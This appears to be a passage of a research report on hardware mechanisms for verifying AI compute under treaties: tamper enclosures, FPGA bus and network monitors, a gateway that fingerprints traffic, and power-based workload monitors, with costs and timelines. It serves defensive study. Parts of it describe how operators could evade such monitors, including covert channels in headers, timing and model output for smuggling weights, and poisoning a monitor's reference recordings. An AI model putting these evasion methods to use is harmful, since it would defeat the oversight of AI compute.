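FPGA prototypes provide no evidence about the kind of one-time-programmable memory an accelerator would use, because they have to store the key elsewhere. A test chip would show how well one factory's memory cell works, but the accelerator may need a different technology. For example, OpenTitan's second-generation chip, OpenTitan Earl Grey 2, replaces flash and fuses with resistive memory to suit recent processes, according to its datasheet. Tests of the first chip's key storage won't settle how secure the new storage is.

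Petrie's main design needs no such memory, but one of his alternatives replaces the random number with a license counter stored in antifuses. These are cells that a high voltage permanently connects. Five years of daily licenses would need about 2,000 bits. The high voltage needed to write them comes from outside the block, and an attacker might be able to cut it off.

### Probing and editing the circuit

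Failure-analysis laboratories use focused ion beams to cut or add connections inside a chip. An attacker could use them to bypass a license counter. An FPGA prototype can't test resistance to this attack, because the FPGA maker designed its physical layout. A 130 nm chip is too easy a target, since its wires and transistors are much larger than an accelerator's. A laboratory that successfully edits the 130 nm chip might still fail on the accelerator.

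Experts disagree about how much protection small features provide. Petrie writes that processes below 7 nm have features finer than most common gallium-beam tools can resolve. LessWrong forum user jonathan h estimates that these tools can edit down to about 7 nm and that the smallest features on an H100 measure 9 to 12 nm.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Petrie relies on node names, which do not give the size of any part of the chip. jonathan h took his feature size from an AI chatbot and assigned the H100 to a 3 nm process, which is newer than the one actually used. Correcting that mistake would probably raise his estimate of the feature size and strengthen his point. He also recruits for TamperSec, a company that makes protective enclosures, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

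The number of edits an attacker must make may matter more than their size. If each edit took an hour, disabling 5,000 of an accelerator's 10,000 security blocks would take about seven months of machine time. But having many blocks gives no protection if an attacker can disable them all with one edit to a shared connection. A university could pay a laboratory to attempt one edit on a 7 nm test chip, but it would need the accelerator's layout to look for shared connections.

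O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller features and additional metal layers make it harder for an attacker to find the right target, but also harder for an inspector to notice that someone has changed it.

### Secure enclosures

An enclosure fits around a finished chip or board, so a university can test the enclosure on a real accelerator without making a chip or seeing Nvidia's RTL. Many designs surround the hardware with a conducting mesh and monitor the mesh for electrical changes. Others send radio waves through the interior and monitor the response for changes. Petrie and Aarne cite one radio prototype and note that researchers had tested it only with metal probes.

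A mesh can also serve as a physically unclonable function. The chip derives its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so damage to the mesh destroys the key even without a battery. But deriving the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so designers may also need active sensors.

Heat is the main difficulty. Suppose a protective layer 0.1 mm thick sits between a cooler and two 800 mm² dies that produce 1,200 watts. If the heat flows evenly, the layer adds:

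```
temperature rise = power × thickness / (conductivity × area)
plastic film:      1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375°C
conductive layer:  1,200 × 0.0001 / (5 × 0.0016)   = 15°C
```

Ordinary plastic therefore can't be used in that position. Petrie and Aarne also consider enclosing the cooler with the chip. Air could pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or a sealed liquid loop could carry heat to the enclosure wall. A group could run its first tests with an electric heater instead of an expensive accelerator.

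False alarms are also a problem, especially if the response destroys the chip. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 enclosures would have about 27 a day. A group could show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that by running 30 enclosures for a year without a false alarm. To show that the cluster would have at most one a day, the group would need to run more than 800 enclosures for a year without one.

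Companies already sell strong enclosures for smaller devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products from IBM and Private Machines with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

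TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Its hiring post, which jonathan h published on LessWrong, says the product prevents nanometer-scale changes to chips and protects governance features from being disabled. The post describes sensor layers and conductive traces but gives no test results, and no independent laboratory appears to have published any. The University of Cambridge's *TAMPER Laboratory* warns that hardware vendors' claims of tamper resistance have often proved unjustified.

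Researchers have tested one destructive response on GPU hardware. A talk at Security BSides Las Vegas (2025) described small explosive charges in a modified heatsink or support plate and reported that they destroyed the hardware effectively. These tests cover only what happens after an alarm, so they don't show whether the sensors would detect a skilled attacker in time.

An enclosure doesn't need to be as strong if guards and inspectors protect the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guarding and inspection, and never relies on seals, unclonable functions or signing keys as the only defense. A tamper-evident enclosure may then be enough, and an independent team could test it by trying to open and reclose several units within the time between inspections.

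## Devices outside the accelerator: when the FPGA is the working device

A university can test a monitoring device on a bus or network link much as it would test an enclosure, by attaching it to an off-the-shelf accelerator. Researchers in China put an FPGA between a server and Nvidia's 7 nm A100, ran language models on the GPU, and measured slowdowns of at most about 6 percent.

Most of the limits on FPGA prototypes of on-die features disappear when the device sits outside the accelerator. The FPGA itself could go into service, so nobody has to estimate the circuit's area or speed in 4 nm transistors. WADJET's gate also ran on an FPGA, but it guarded a small accelerator on the same chip, while an external device can guard a commercial one. However, an external device has to keep up with real traffic, and it can check only what passes along the link.

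### Data rates

Petrie and Aarne propose a retrofitted device that could replace the network card or use PCIe, the standard bus between an accelerator and the rest of its server. NVLink, which connects Nvidia's GPUs directly to each other, is harder to reach, as are the wires between a GPU and its memory.

The table compares these connections with commercial FPGA network cards and taps (devices that copy passing traffic). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the speeds of these cards and taps as 10 to 400 gigabits a second, so the fastest carry 50 gigabytes a second.

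| Connection | Data rate | Multiple of a 400-gigabit FPGA device |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network card (Nvidia ConnectX-8) | 100 GB/s | 2 |
| PCIe bus of an H100 | 128 GB/s | 2.6 |
| NVLink of an H100 | 900 GB/s | 18 |
| Memory of an H100 | about 3,000 GB/s | 60 |

The PCIe and NVLink rates add both directions together, so a device that carries 400 gigabits a second each way comes closer to them than the table suggests. A group could cover a network card or PCIe bus with two or three such devices, or start with a slower card. NVLink and memory are too fast to cover this way, and the gap is growing. Nvidia's specifications for the B200 list about 1.8 terabytes a second for NVLink and 8 for memory, which are 36 and 160 times the FPGA device's one-way rate.

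The main obstacle is probably getting data into the FPGA, not a shortage of logic. Cankaya and colleagues cite a circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, that processes 34 gigabits a second with about 5,500 lookup tables. Hashing all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 700 copies and 3.9 million tables, less than half of those on AMD's VP1902. But the traffic is hard to tap because the GPU and its memory sit in one package, with no connector between them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge taps on NVLink or memory very difficult for this reason and because NVLink is proprietary. They expect fewer problems with taps between servers, where rates are around 100 gigabytes a second and the parts are more modular, but those taps reveal less.

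### The cost of encryption

A flexHEG interlock would ideally encrypt the traffic as well as read it, so that nobody could change or copy the data outside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work this would take with AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and detects changes to it. They count about 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for detecting changes, then divide the total by the H100's peak rate of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

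Their line for PCIe contains a mistake. It uses the memory rate of 3,000 gigabytes a second but gives the answer for 128:

```
as printed:    3,000 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11.4%, not the 0.5% stated
corrected:       128 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) =  0.5%

network card:    100 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) =  0.4%
NVLink:          900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) =  3.4%
memory:        3,000 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11.4%
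```

The stated conclusion for PCIe is therefore right, and only the rate in the formula is wrong. All of these percentages are rough estimates of how much dedicated hardware an interlock would need relative to the accelerator, because the H100 reaches its peak rate only in matrix multiplication, and its matrix circuits can't run AES.

Operation counts don't predict how much encryption would slow a real workload. The H100 can already encrypt its own PCIe traffic. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead below 7 percent when the GPU runs a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and near zero with 70 billion. Other studies have found that the H100's protected mode adds more than 20 percent to the time a user waits for a complete answer. Much of such a delay can come from copying data and waiting for it, which operation counts leave out.

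An interlock can avoid some of the waiting. AES-GCM produces a stream of random-looking bits that doesn't depend on the data, so the hardware can compute it in advance and combine it with each byte on arrival. The device must never reuse a starting number with the same key, since an attacker could then work out secret values. If the interlock is too slow to authenticate everything, it could check a random sample.

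Encryption could also control which accelerators work together. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a random key for its outgoing traffic and sends the key only to approved partners, so an accelerator outside the group can't decrypt the data. A university could try this with FPGA network cards and a few real GPUs. But an attacker who breaks into a single device obtains the keys of every device that sends to it.

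### ccAI, an FPGA in front of commercial accelerators

The FPGA that researchers attached to the A100 belongs to a system that Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, designed for cloud customers who don't trust the cloud operator. The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine, whose memory the server's processor shields from the operator. An Intel Agilex 7 FPGA sits on the PCIe bus between the server and the accelerator, and all traffic passes through it:

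1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the model and the customer's data.
2. The FPGA compares each PCIe packet's type, sender and address with a table of rules, and blocks packets that match no permitted case.
3. It decrypts sensitive packets, checks that nobody has changed them, and passes them to the accelerator. For ordinary commands it checks only for changes, and it forwards routine signals as they are.
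4. It encrypts the results on the way back. When the job ends, it clears the accelerator's memory.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes an earlier design that linked an FPGA controller to four GPUs through a PCIe switch. According to Wang and colleagues, its customers had to adapt their programs to special commands. ccAI works with unmodified programs and drivers. The team ran it with Nvidia's A100, T4 and an RTX 4090-series card, and with accelerators from Tenstorrent and the Chinese company Enflame.

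| Test | Added time |
|---|---:|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on the A100, one request at a time | 0.05–0.71% |
| Same model, 24 to 96 requests at once | 5.15–5.67% |
| Same model, time until the first word | 0.60–6.13% |
| Nine models with 1.3 to 83 billion parameters | 0.02–4.76% |
| Five accelerators, one small model on each | 0.34–2.40% |
| A100 with the PCIe bus at half speed | 4.55% |

A user of the real GPU would experience these same delays, so no one has to convert clock cycles to another chip. The delays depend heavily on engineering. The same tasks took roughly eight to ten times as long before the team reduced the number of messages between the server and the FPGA and sped up the encryption software. Estimating the encryption work on paper would not have revealed this slowdown.

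The fastest bus in the tests had 16 lanes at 16 gigatransfers a second, half the rate of an H100's bus. Each FPGA served one accelerator, and all the published tests ran only inference. ccAI doesn't support SXM, the socket for Nvidia's main data-center modules. Drawing conclusions about large training runs would require repeating the measurements on a server with eight linked H100s.

ccAI's threat model also differs from a treaty's. ccAI protects the customer's work from the server's operator and from anyone who taps the bus. It assumes the accelerator's maker is trustworthy and does not cover side channels or denial of service. In a treaty, the customer might be the party under inspection, but in ccAI the customer's software sets the packet rules, so an inspector would need control over those rules and the FPGA's configuration.

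The FPGA still sits where a flexHEG interlock needs to be on the bus. It handles the model, data and commands unencrypted, and ccAI's design puts it in a sealed, sensor-equipped case with the accelerator. A group could keep this hardware and replace the privacy rules with a usage meter or a record of commands. The existing functions use about 219,000 lookup tables, four-fifths of them for encryption and integrity checks.

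### The Secure Gateway Device

An inspector could monitor the data center's connections to the outside world instead of each accelerator. Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that records a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The inspector can later pick a fingerprint and ask the operator to account for the data behind it. This is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden computation out unnoticed, though it doesn't prevent the computation itself.

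The difficulty is that an operator can hide messages in traffic that looks ordinary. For example, a computer that opens a connection chooses a port number, and that choice alone can carry about 15 bits. The gateway is meant to remove such freedom while leaving the connection usable:

1. The operator and the inspector each supply a random-number device. Each device commits to a value before learning the other's, then both reveal their values and combine them bit by bit. Neither side can steer the result. The gateway prepares these numbers in advance so that packets don't have to wait.
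2. The gateway overwrites the free fields in each packet's header. It uses the shared random numbers for ports and starting sequence numbers and sets padding to zero. A table with about 200 bytes per connection lets it translate replies back.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message. It also has to fix the number and order of packets for each connection, because an operator who controls thousands of connections could otherwise encode data in the order.
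4. It computes a hash of the contents, a short value that practically identifies the data but doesn't reveal it. Only the hashes go to the inspector, over a separate optical fiber.
5. Passive splitters send part of the light in the fibers to each side. The operator can confirm that nothing except hashes reaches the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that the operator hasn't altered them.

With the splitters, the two sides don't need to agree on a processor they both trust. Each side can supply some of the processors and use the copied light to check the other's.

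To test a claim, the inspector chooses stored hashes at random. The operator sends the original requests and answers to a secure facility, which runs the model again and compares the result. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. Each hash has to cover enough text to protect the operator's private data. If a hash covered only a single word fragment, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible fragments and look up the original text. Cankaya and colleagues suggest grouping at least ten fragments per hash, or computing each hash over many packets.

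The data rates are low. If 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 word fragments a second and the data center sends each fragment in a 200-byte message, the total is 40 gigabytes a second, less than one ConnectX-8 network card can carry. Twelve of the SHA-3 circuits could hash it all, using 13 percent of the lookup tables on an FPGA that costs about $4,000. This estimate covers chatbot traffic, and a data center that served video or moved training data would send more.

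So far the gateway exists only as a Python simulation that runs at about 39 megabits a second. The proposed FPGA device would have to handle links of 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as fast. That speed looks achievable, since other researchers have used programmable network switches to build equipment that rewrites headers on such links. But those researchers assumed that one party could be trusted with the equipment. Software also can't show whether the splitters, the timing and the exchange of random numbers work together in practice. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with one AI server, one FPGA gateway and one checking server.

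Even with a perfect gateway, an operator could hide data in the model's text output. Rounding differences can change a model's answer slightly when it runs again, so the checking facility has to tolerate small deviations. An operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Preventing this requires models that give exactly the same answer each time, or a way to remove the differences. The inspector would also have to be sure that no data can leave by radio, power line or hidden cable.

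### What the traffic doesn't reveal

Baker and colleagues point out that every external method has to infer what a chip is doing, which leaves room for error and evasion. After a server sends a model and data across the PCIe bus, the GPU can compute for a long time using only its own memory. If several GPUs train together over NVLink, the updates they exchange don't need to cross the PCIe bus. A device like ccAI's could record the programs sent to each GPU, but not the intermediate results.

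The device could read some of those results from GPU memory, which Nvidia allows other hardware to do over PCIe, so an FPGA in a spare slot might take snapshots. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled owner could forge the data it receives, and that Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks such reads.

More data isn't necessarily enough either. A tap that copied 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or analyze it immediately. The analysis has to establish that a cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. An operator could disguise a model's weights as harmless output or generate forbidden training data inside the cluster.

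### Power and location prototypes

Power consumption offers a check that doesn't depend on the traffic. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures it at high resolution, and later studies have tested the idea on Nvidia's H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used five-second recordings, 930 of ordinary workloads and 680 of deliberately disguised ones. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier on such recordings, and it separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar model families. Its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent against one unfamiliar disguise, but a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

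A different approach is to build a monitor from examples of permitted work alone and flag anything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around an H200's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. When short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

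These are strong results for one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need stricter rules or a way to combine alarms. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the monitor.

The reference recordings are a weak point, because the inspector makes them on the operator's own hardware. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of threshold recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor still recognized undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have found nothing wrong.

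Location checks are at an earlier stage. Longview Philanthropy, in a call for research proposals, describes an initial prototype that relies on the server's CPU, which the owner controls and could use to answer for a GPU somewhere else. Longview sought a version that signs the reply in Nvidia's hardware and locates the chip to within about 100 to 500 kilometers. It also listed response times below 5 milliseconds as a possible improvement. A 5-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 750 kilometers, so a useful system needs nearby servers and fast replies. The system also has to withstand owners who delay replies or extract the signing key.

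### Whether an FPGA is easier to audit

Both sides of an agreement would want to inspect the device, and FPGAs have some advantages here. Petrie and Aarne argue that anyone can audit a published configuration, and that irregularities may be easier to spot in an FPGA's repeating grid than in an ordinary chip. Users can also load different layouts of the same logic, so a saboteur who secretly altered one lookup table at the factory could not know whether that table would later hold part of a key check or go unused. Cankaya and colleagues make a similar point about supply chains, and note that military networks and financial regulators already rely on FPGA equipment.

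The argument is weaker for the parts of an FPGA that don't change. The input and output circuits are in fixed places, so a saboteur knows where the traffic will pass. Many FPGAs also contain ordinary processors. In ccAI, one of these runs the software that checks the FPGA's configuration at startup, so an inspector would have to examine that processor as well as the grid.

As with WADJET, an owner who controls the loading process could replace the audited circuit. ccAI therefore measures the configuration each time it starts and signs a report that a remote user can check. A treaty partner would have to trust the key that signs the report. Petrie and Aarne instead suggest running the same instructions on guarantee processors from several manufacturers and comparing the results. With three processors, the device could act on the answer that two of them share.

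## From prototype to deployed silicon: partners, time and money

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for Nvidia and its rivals to add a governance feature to their accelerators and for older chips without it to stop being useful for frontier training. If the companies began in December 2026, that process would end between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne think firmware or an add-on device could reach data centers in two to four years if it proves easy to fit into existing servers. A university can't complete any of these routes alone, because somebody else owns the chip design, the signing key or the server.

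### Four routes into a data center

| Route | Who must cooperate | What a university prototype contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Block in the vendor's next chip | The accelerator's designer, for each type of chip | Tested RTL, proofs and an area estimate |
| Vendor-signed firmware | Whoever holds the component's signing key | A working program, and attacks on the existing protections |
| Replacement network card | The data center's operator, ideally with the accelerator's designer | A working device, probably at reduced speed |
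| Separate companion chip | The operator, and the server's maker if the chip needs a new connection | Possibly the complete chip design |

An owner could divert some accelerators before anyone attached an external device. A block on the accelerator's own die closes this gap in the supply chain, because every chip made from the same masks contains it. But the designer has to share proprietary details and repeat the work for each type of accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the guarantee processor as a self-contained block, and a university could supply the RTL for it. The vendor would still have to do the layout and search for bypasses, and might find performance problems only in the finished chip, as Arm did with Morello.

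Putting the license check in firmware avoids the redesign. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, and some of them serve as a system processor with access to the whole chip, including the memory controllers. The cores use RISC-V, an open instruction set, so a university could write a license-checking program and test it on an open RISC-V core. However, Nvidia's GPUs will only accept a version that Nvidia has signed. Several other companies make programmable parts for the same boards, so a group that Nvidia turned down could approach one of them.

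The signing key is also a political problem, because its holder can later replace the program. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if a set number of named parties have signed it. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the vendor's key so that a treaty's inspectors approve updates instead. A university can test either scheme on an FPGA, but the vendor would have to build it into the real chip.

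Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It sits on the path between servers, and operators can already swap it. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in its version of the NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs. But large cloud companies have built their own encryption and network management around such cards, so replacing them with a flexHEG version would be costly.

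Researchers could use programmable cards to test Petrie and Aarne's method for counting the operations behind a model trained on many accelerators. Adding the accelerators' totals would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. In the proposed method, each card keeps a separate count for every contributing accelerator and attaches these counts to any data it sends. The receiving card keeps the higher count for each accelerator, and the counts are summed only at the end.

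At 28 bytes per accelerator, a list covering a million accelerators takes 28 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. A few cards and GPUs would be enough to test the logic. The card still depends on an accurate count from its own accelerator, and data sent over NVLink would bypass the lists.

A companion chip could go on a plug-in card, such as the removable management module that many servers already have. This module monitors the board and has access to readings such as power consumption. An operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard, and a slower module would hardly affect the accelerator. A university could design more of the final product on this route than on the others. But the module is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

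### The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne add two periods:

```
change all leading accelerator designs    1.0 to 4.0 years
displace older chips                      2.7 to 3.9 years
total                                     3.7 to 7.9 years
```

They call the first range a rough estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but according to some sources, a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. One year therefore seems plausible only for a small addition to a chip that is still in design. If the redesign took three years, the total would be 5.7 to 6.9 years.

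The second range comes from Epoch AI's data on how fast new Nvidia chips have overtaken old ones, and it depends on continued growth. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, the chips in use when a new generation launches would make up 11 percent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years. If doubling took 20 months instead, reaching those shares would take 5.4 to 7.8 years, and the whole process would take 6.4 to 11.8 years. Petrie and Aarne warn that growth may slow after 2030, when AI would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

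Even then, the older chips would exist. Epoch AI's assumed shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units would fill at least 45 clusters of 100,000 units each. A treaty might prohibit a model trained on such a cluster in 2034 even if the model were well behind the frontier. The parties would therefore need to register or inspect the old chips for years after the new ones became standard.

The estimate also starts when the manufacturer begins active work, so it leaves out the time needed to develop a prototype, persuade the manufacturer and negotiate the rules. It includes no time for a second redesign if a security flaw forces one. Under a treaty between the United States and China, Chinese accelerator makers would have to go through the same process.

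Ansari cites a similar figure of 5.5 to 8 years for on-chip metering, with 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread. This is weak confirmation because the figure comes from a 2024 report that Aarne co-wrote.

### What the roadmap would cost

For a faster route, Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million. It would fit existing accelerators with a tamper-evident enclosure and a network card containing a guarantee processor. They estimate the labor for each part:

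| Part of the project | Person-years |
|---|---:|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor: study of existing parts | 2–4 |
| Guarantee processor: design of a new block | 10–40 |
| A way to describe what accelerators compute and check that the description is true | about 24 |
| Automated checks of treaty rules | 4–14 or more |
| Total | 42–92 or more |

At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, including overhead, the labor would cost about $10 million to $23 million. That would leave most of the $100 million for equipment, chips, outside security tests and fitting everything into real servers. Petrie and Aarne regard that last task as the main uncertainty. The 10 to 40 person-years for the processor block look reasonable compared with Occamy, which took at most about 31. However, Occamy's team could reuse years of earlier work and did not have to design against attacks by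 governments.

Philanthropists have offered much less. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million in total through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which was open until June 6, 2025. The call covered location checks, licensing, enclosures, security tests and workshops. Longview preferred firmware and retrofits to new chip designs because it wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. It also considered funding a new research organization to produce working flexHEGs in two to three years. The first grant would have been $2 million to $10 million, which could have used up the call's whole budget. At the assumed labor cost, $2 million pays for eight person-years, so the organization would have needed further donors.

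Longview Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a list of awards from the call. It wrote in a review of its work in 2025 that it had directed over $50 million that year across all its causes and had helped catalyze the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. Its private fund for AI supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025, but Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering donations of more than $100,000 (*Frontier AI Fund*).

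More is public about an earlier round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes grants meant to show that flexHEG is feasible, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The fund expected to distribute $4.1 million, slightly more than planned, according to its announcement as reproduced by the grant-listing site Granted AI. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Standards Infrastructure Project* records $564,000 from that round for a project at the company Earendil. Longterm Wiki lists a separate $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for Saturn Data to work on flexHEG prototypes.

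Even if Longview spent its full $10 million, these sources would total less than $15 million, divided among many projects. The published results are parts of a system, such as the power-measuring prototype and the first location check. Nobody appears to have published a complete flexHEG, with a guarantee processor, an enclosure and automated checks working together on a frontier accelerator.

| Budget | Enough for | Not enough for |
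|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | One of the largest FPGAs or a small 16 nm test chip, if students do the design | Paid engineers or outside security tests |
| $500,000 | Two person-years on a prototype | A complete guarantee processor |
| $2–10 million | 8 to 40 person-years, so probably a processor block at the upper end | The block plus an enclosure, automated checks and deployment |
| $10–100 million | A working retrofit, if Petrie and Aarne are right | A new accelerator |

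Academic discounts can also make a test chip look cheaper than it is. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by Flashbots, a blockchain research group exploring secure chips, puts the price of licensing commercial design software at several million dollars. Academic licenses don't cover commercial products, so a team that turns its test chip into a commercial product may have to spend more on software than it spent on the test chip.

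High volume makes the product affordable. If a companion chip cost $10 million to develop and operators installed it beside 100,000 accelerators, development would add $100 to the cost of each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary conditions, 5 percent under regulation and 20 percent with high-level political support. For an accelerator with an assumed price of $30,000, 1 percent is $300, which would have to cover the enclosure and installation as well as the chip.

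### Public funding and legal incentives

TSMC's university discounts and public support for Europractice make test chips cheaper. But neither gives universities access to a vendor's design or signing key, so by late 2026 neither had given them a way to get their designs into commercial accelerators.

Laws gave vendors little reason to offer that access. Ansari found in April 2026 that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

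In its call, Longview cited American export rules as a source of demand, including limits on how fast model weights could leave a data center in certain countries and the use of reply times to prove a location. Both appear to come from a January 2025 rule that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind. A company that had started developing a governance feature to meet the rule would have lost its legal incentive long before the chip was ready.

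### Making the companion chip on a mature node

A separate governance chip doesn't have to be fast enough to train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts this as an advantage, since a high-performance chip that rival governments both trust would be hard to build and has little precedent. Designers could therefore use a mature node, which would make the chip easier to inspect and give them more factories to choose from.

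Inspectors would need to photograph every layer of a sample chip. Suppose their microscope records 10 million pixels a second and needs pixels of 20 nm for a 130 nm chip and 4 nm for an H100:

```
5 mm² companion chip: 5 mm² / (20 nm)²  = 12.5 billion pixels, 21 minutes per layer
814 mm² H100:         814 mm² / (4 nm)² = 51 trillion pixels, 59 days per layer
```

Most of this difference comes from chip size. A 5 mm² chip made in the H100's process would take about nine hours per layer, which is longer than 21 minutes but still practical for a few samples. The larger features also make the images easier to interpret, but a change only to the doping would still be very hard to see.

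It is also unclear how many changes a laboratory would find. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) survey methods for reverse-engineering chips and report that research has grown steadily for two decades but is so scattered across communities that the state of the art is difficult to assess. A university could alter a few cells in some test chips and ask an independent laboratory to find the changes. That would give treaty partners a measured detection rate for the node they plan to use.

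The choice of factories matters because neither side is likely to trust the other's. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that most chip designers have no factory of their own and rely on foundries abroad, especially for the most advanced nodes. The United States, Germany, Taiwan, Singapore and China all have foundries for mature nodes. Each party could therefore have its own copy of the guarantee processor made in a factory it trusts, for use in the cross-checks that Petrie and Aarne propose. However, if the device stops whenever the chips disagree, one compromised chip can shut down the accelerator.

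Speed limits how old the node can be. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to recompute the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processing units, though they say a slower one could be workable. Even if Blackwell were only as fast as an H100, that would mean about 10 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A multiplier with its adder does two operations per tick and takes roughly 500 gates, which is another assumption:

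```
130 nm at 200 MHz: 25,800 multipliers × 500 = 12.9 million gates, about 215 mm²
40 nm at 500 MHz:  10,300 multipliers × 500 =  5.2 million gates, about   4 mm²
```

A 130 nm chip could thus check licenses and sign records, but would be impractically large if it had to recompute that much of an accelerator's work. A 40 nm chip, which still uses a mature node, could do both, though this doesn't count the area needed for memory and wiring. Neither could carry a modern network card's traffic without much faster input and output circuits.

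The main disadvantage of a mature-node companion chip is that it is harder to protect physically. Its larger features are easier to probe and edit, and an attacker can instead target its connection to the accelerator. The chip therefore depends heavily on its enclosure, and suits agreements with regular inspections better than those without.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) examines attacks at every stage from design to fabrication and concludes that no single countermeasure is sufficient. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and neutral organizations to carry them out. Data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets could help these organizations work with secretive manufacturers. A companion chip fits this approach well because it is small and a successful attack on it would be serious.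 The parties could watch its production closely and destroy many samples, which would be much harder with millions of accelerators.

### Whether to build, wait or avoid on-chip mechanisms

The case for starting prototypes now is based on lead times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists flexHEG among the measures that need substantial work in advance, even if governments later have the political will. Petrie and Aarne add that code and circuit blocks from a network-card prototype could later be used in an accelerator, so the effort would not be wasted if the first route failed. Ansari also sees reason to hurry, because controls on chips are practical while a few companies dominate manufacturing, and that period may end before the features are ready.

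Leaving some of the work to vendors may also make sense, because they have the designs and keys and some commercial reasons to improve security. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have introduced or announced forms of confidential computing, which lets several parties combine secret data in a program they have all approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of these systems in a pilot of private safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Petrie and Aarne give tamper-resistant enclosures a lower priority than tamper-evident ones, because companies will probably develop the tamper-resistant kind anyway to protect model weights.

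The vendors' record is mixed, though. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Experts told them that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products and are very hard to persuade to give up performance for security. University groups could therefore help by testing the features that vendors already sell, and Longview's call also offered to fund such testing.

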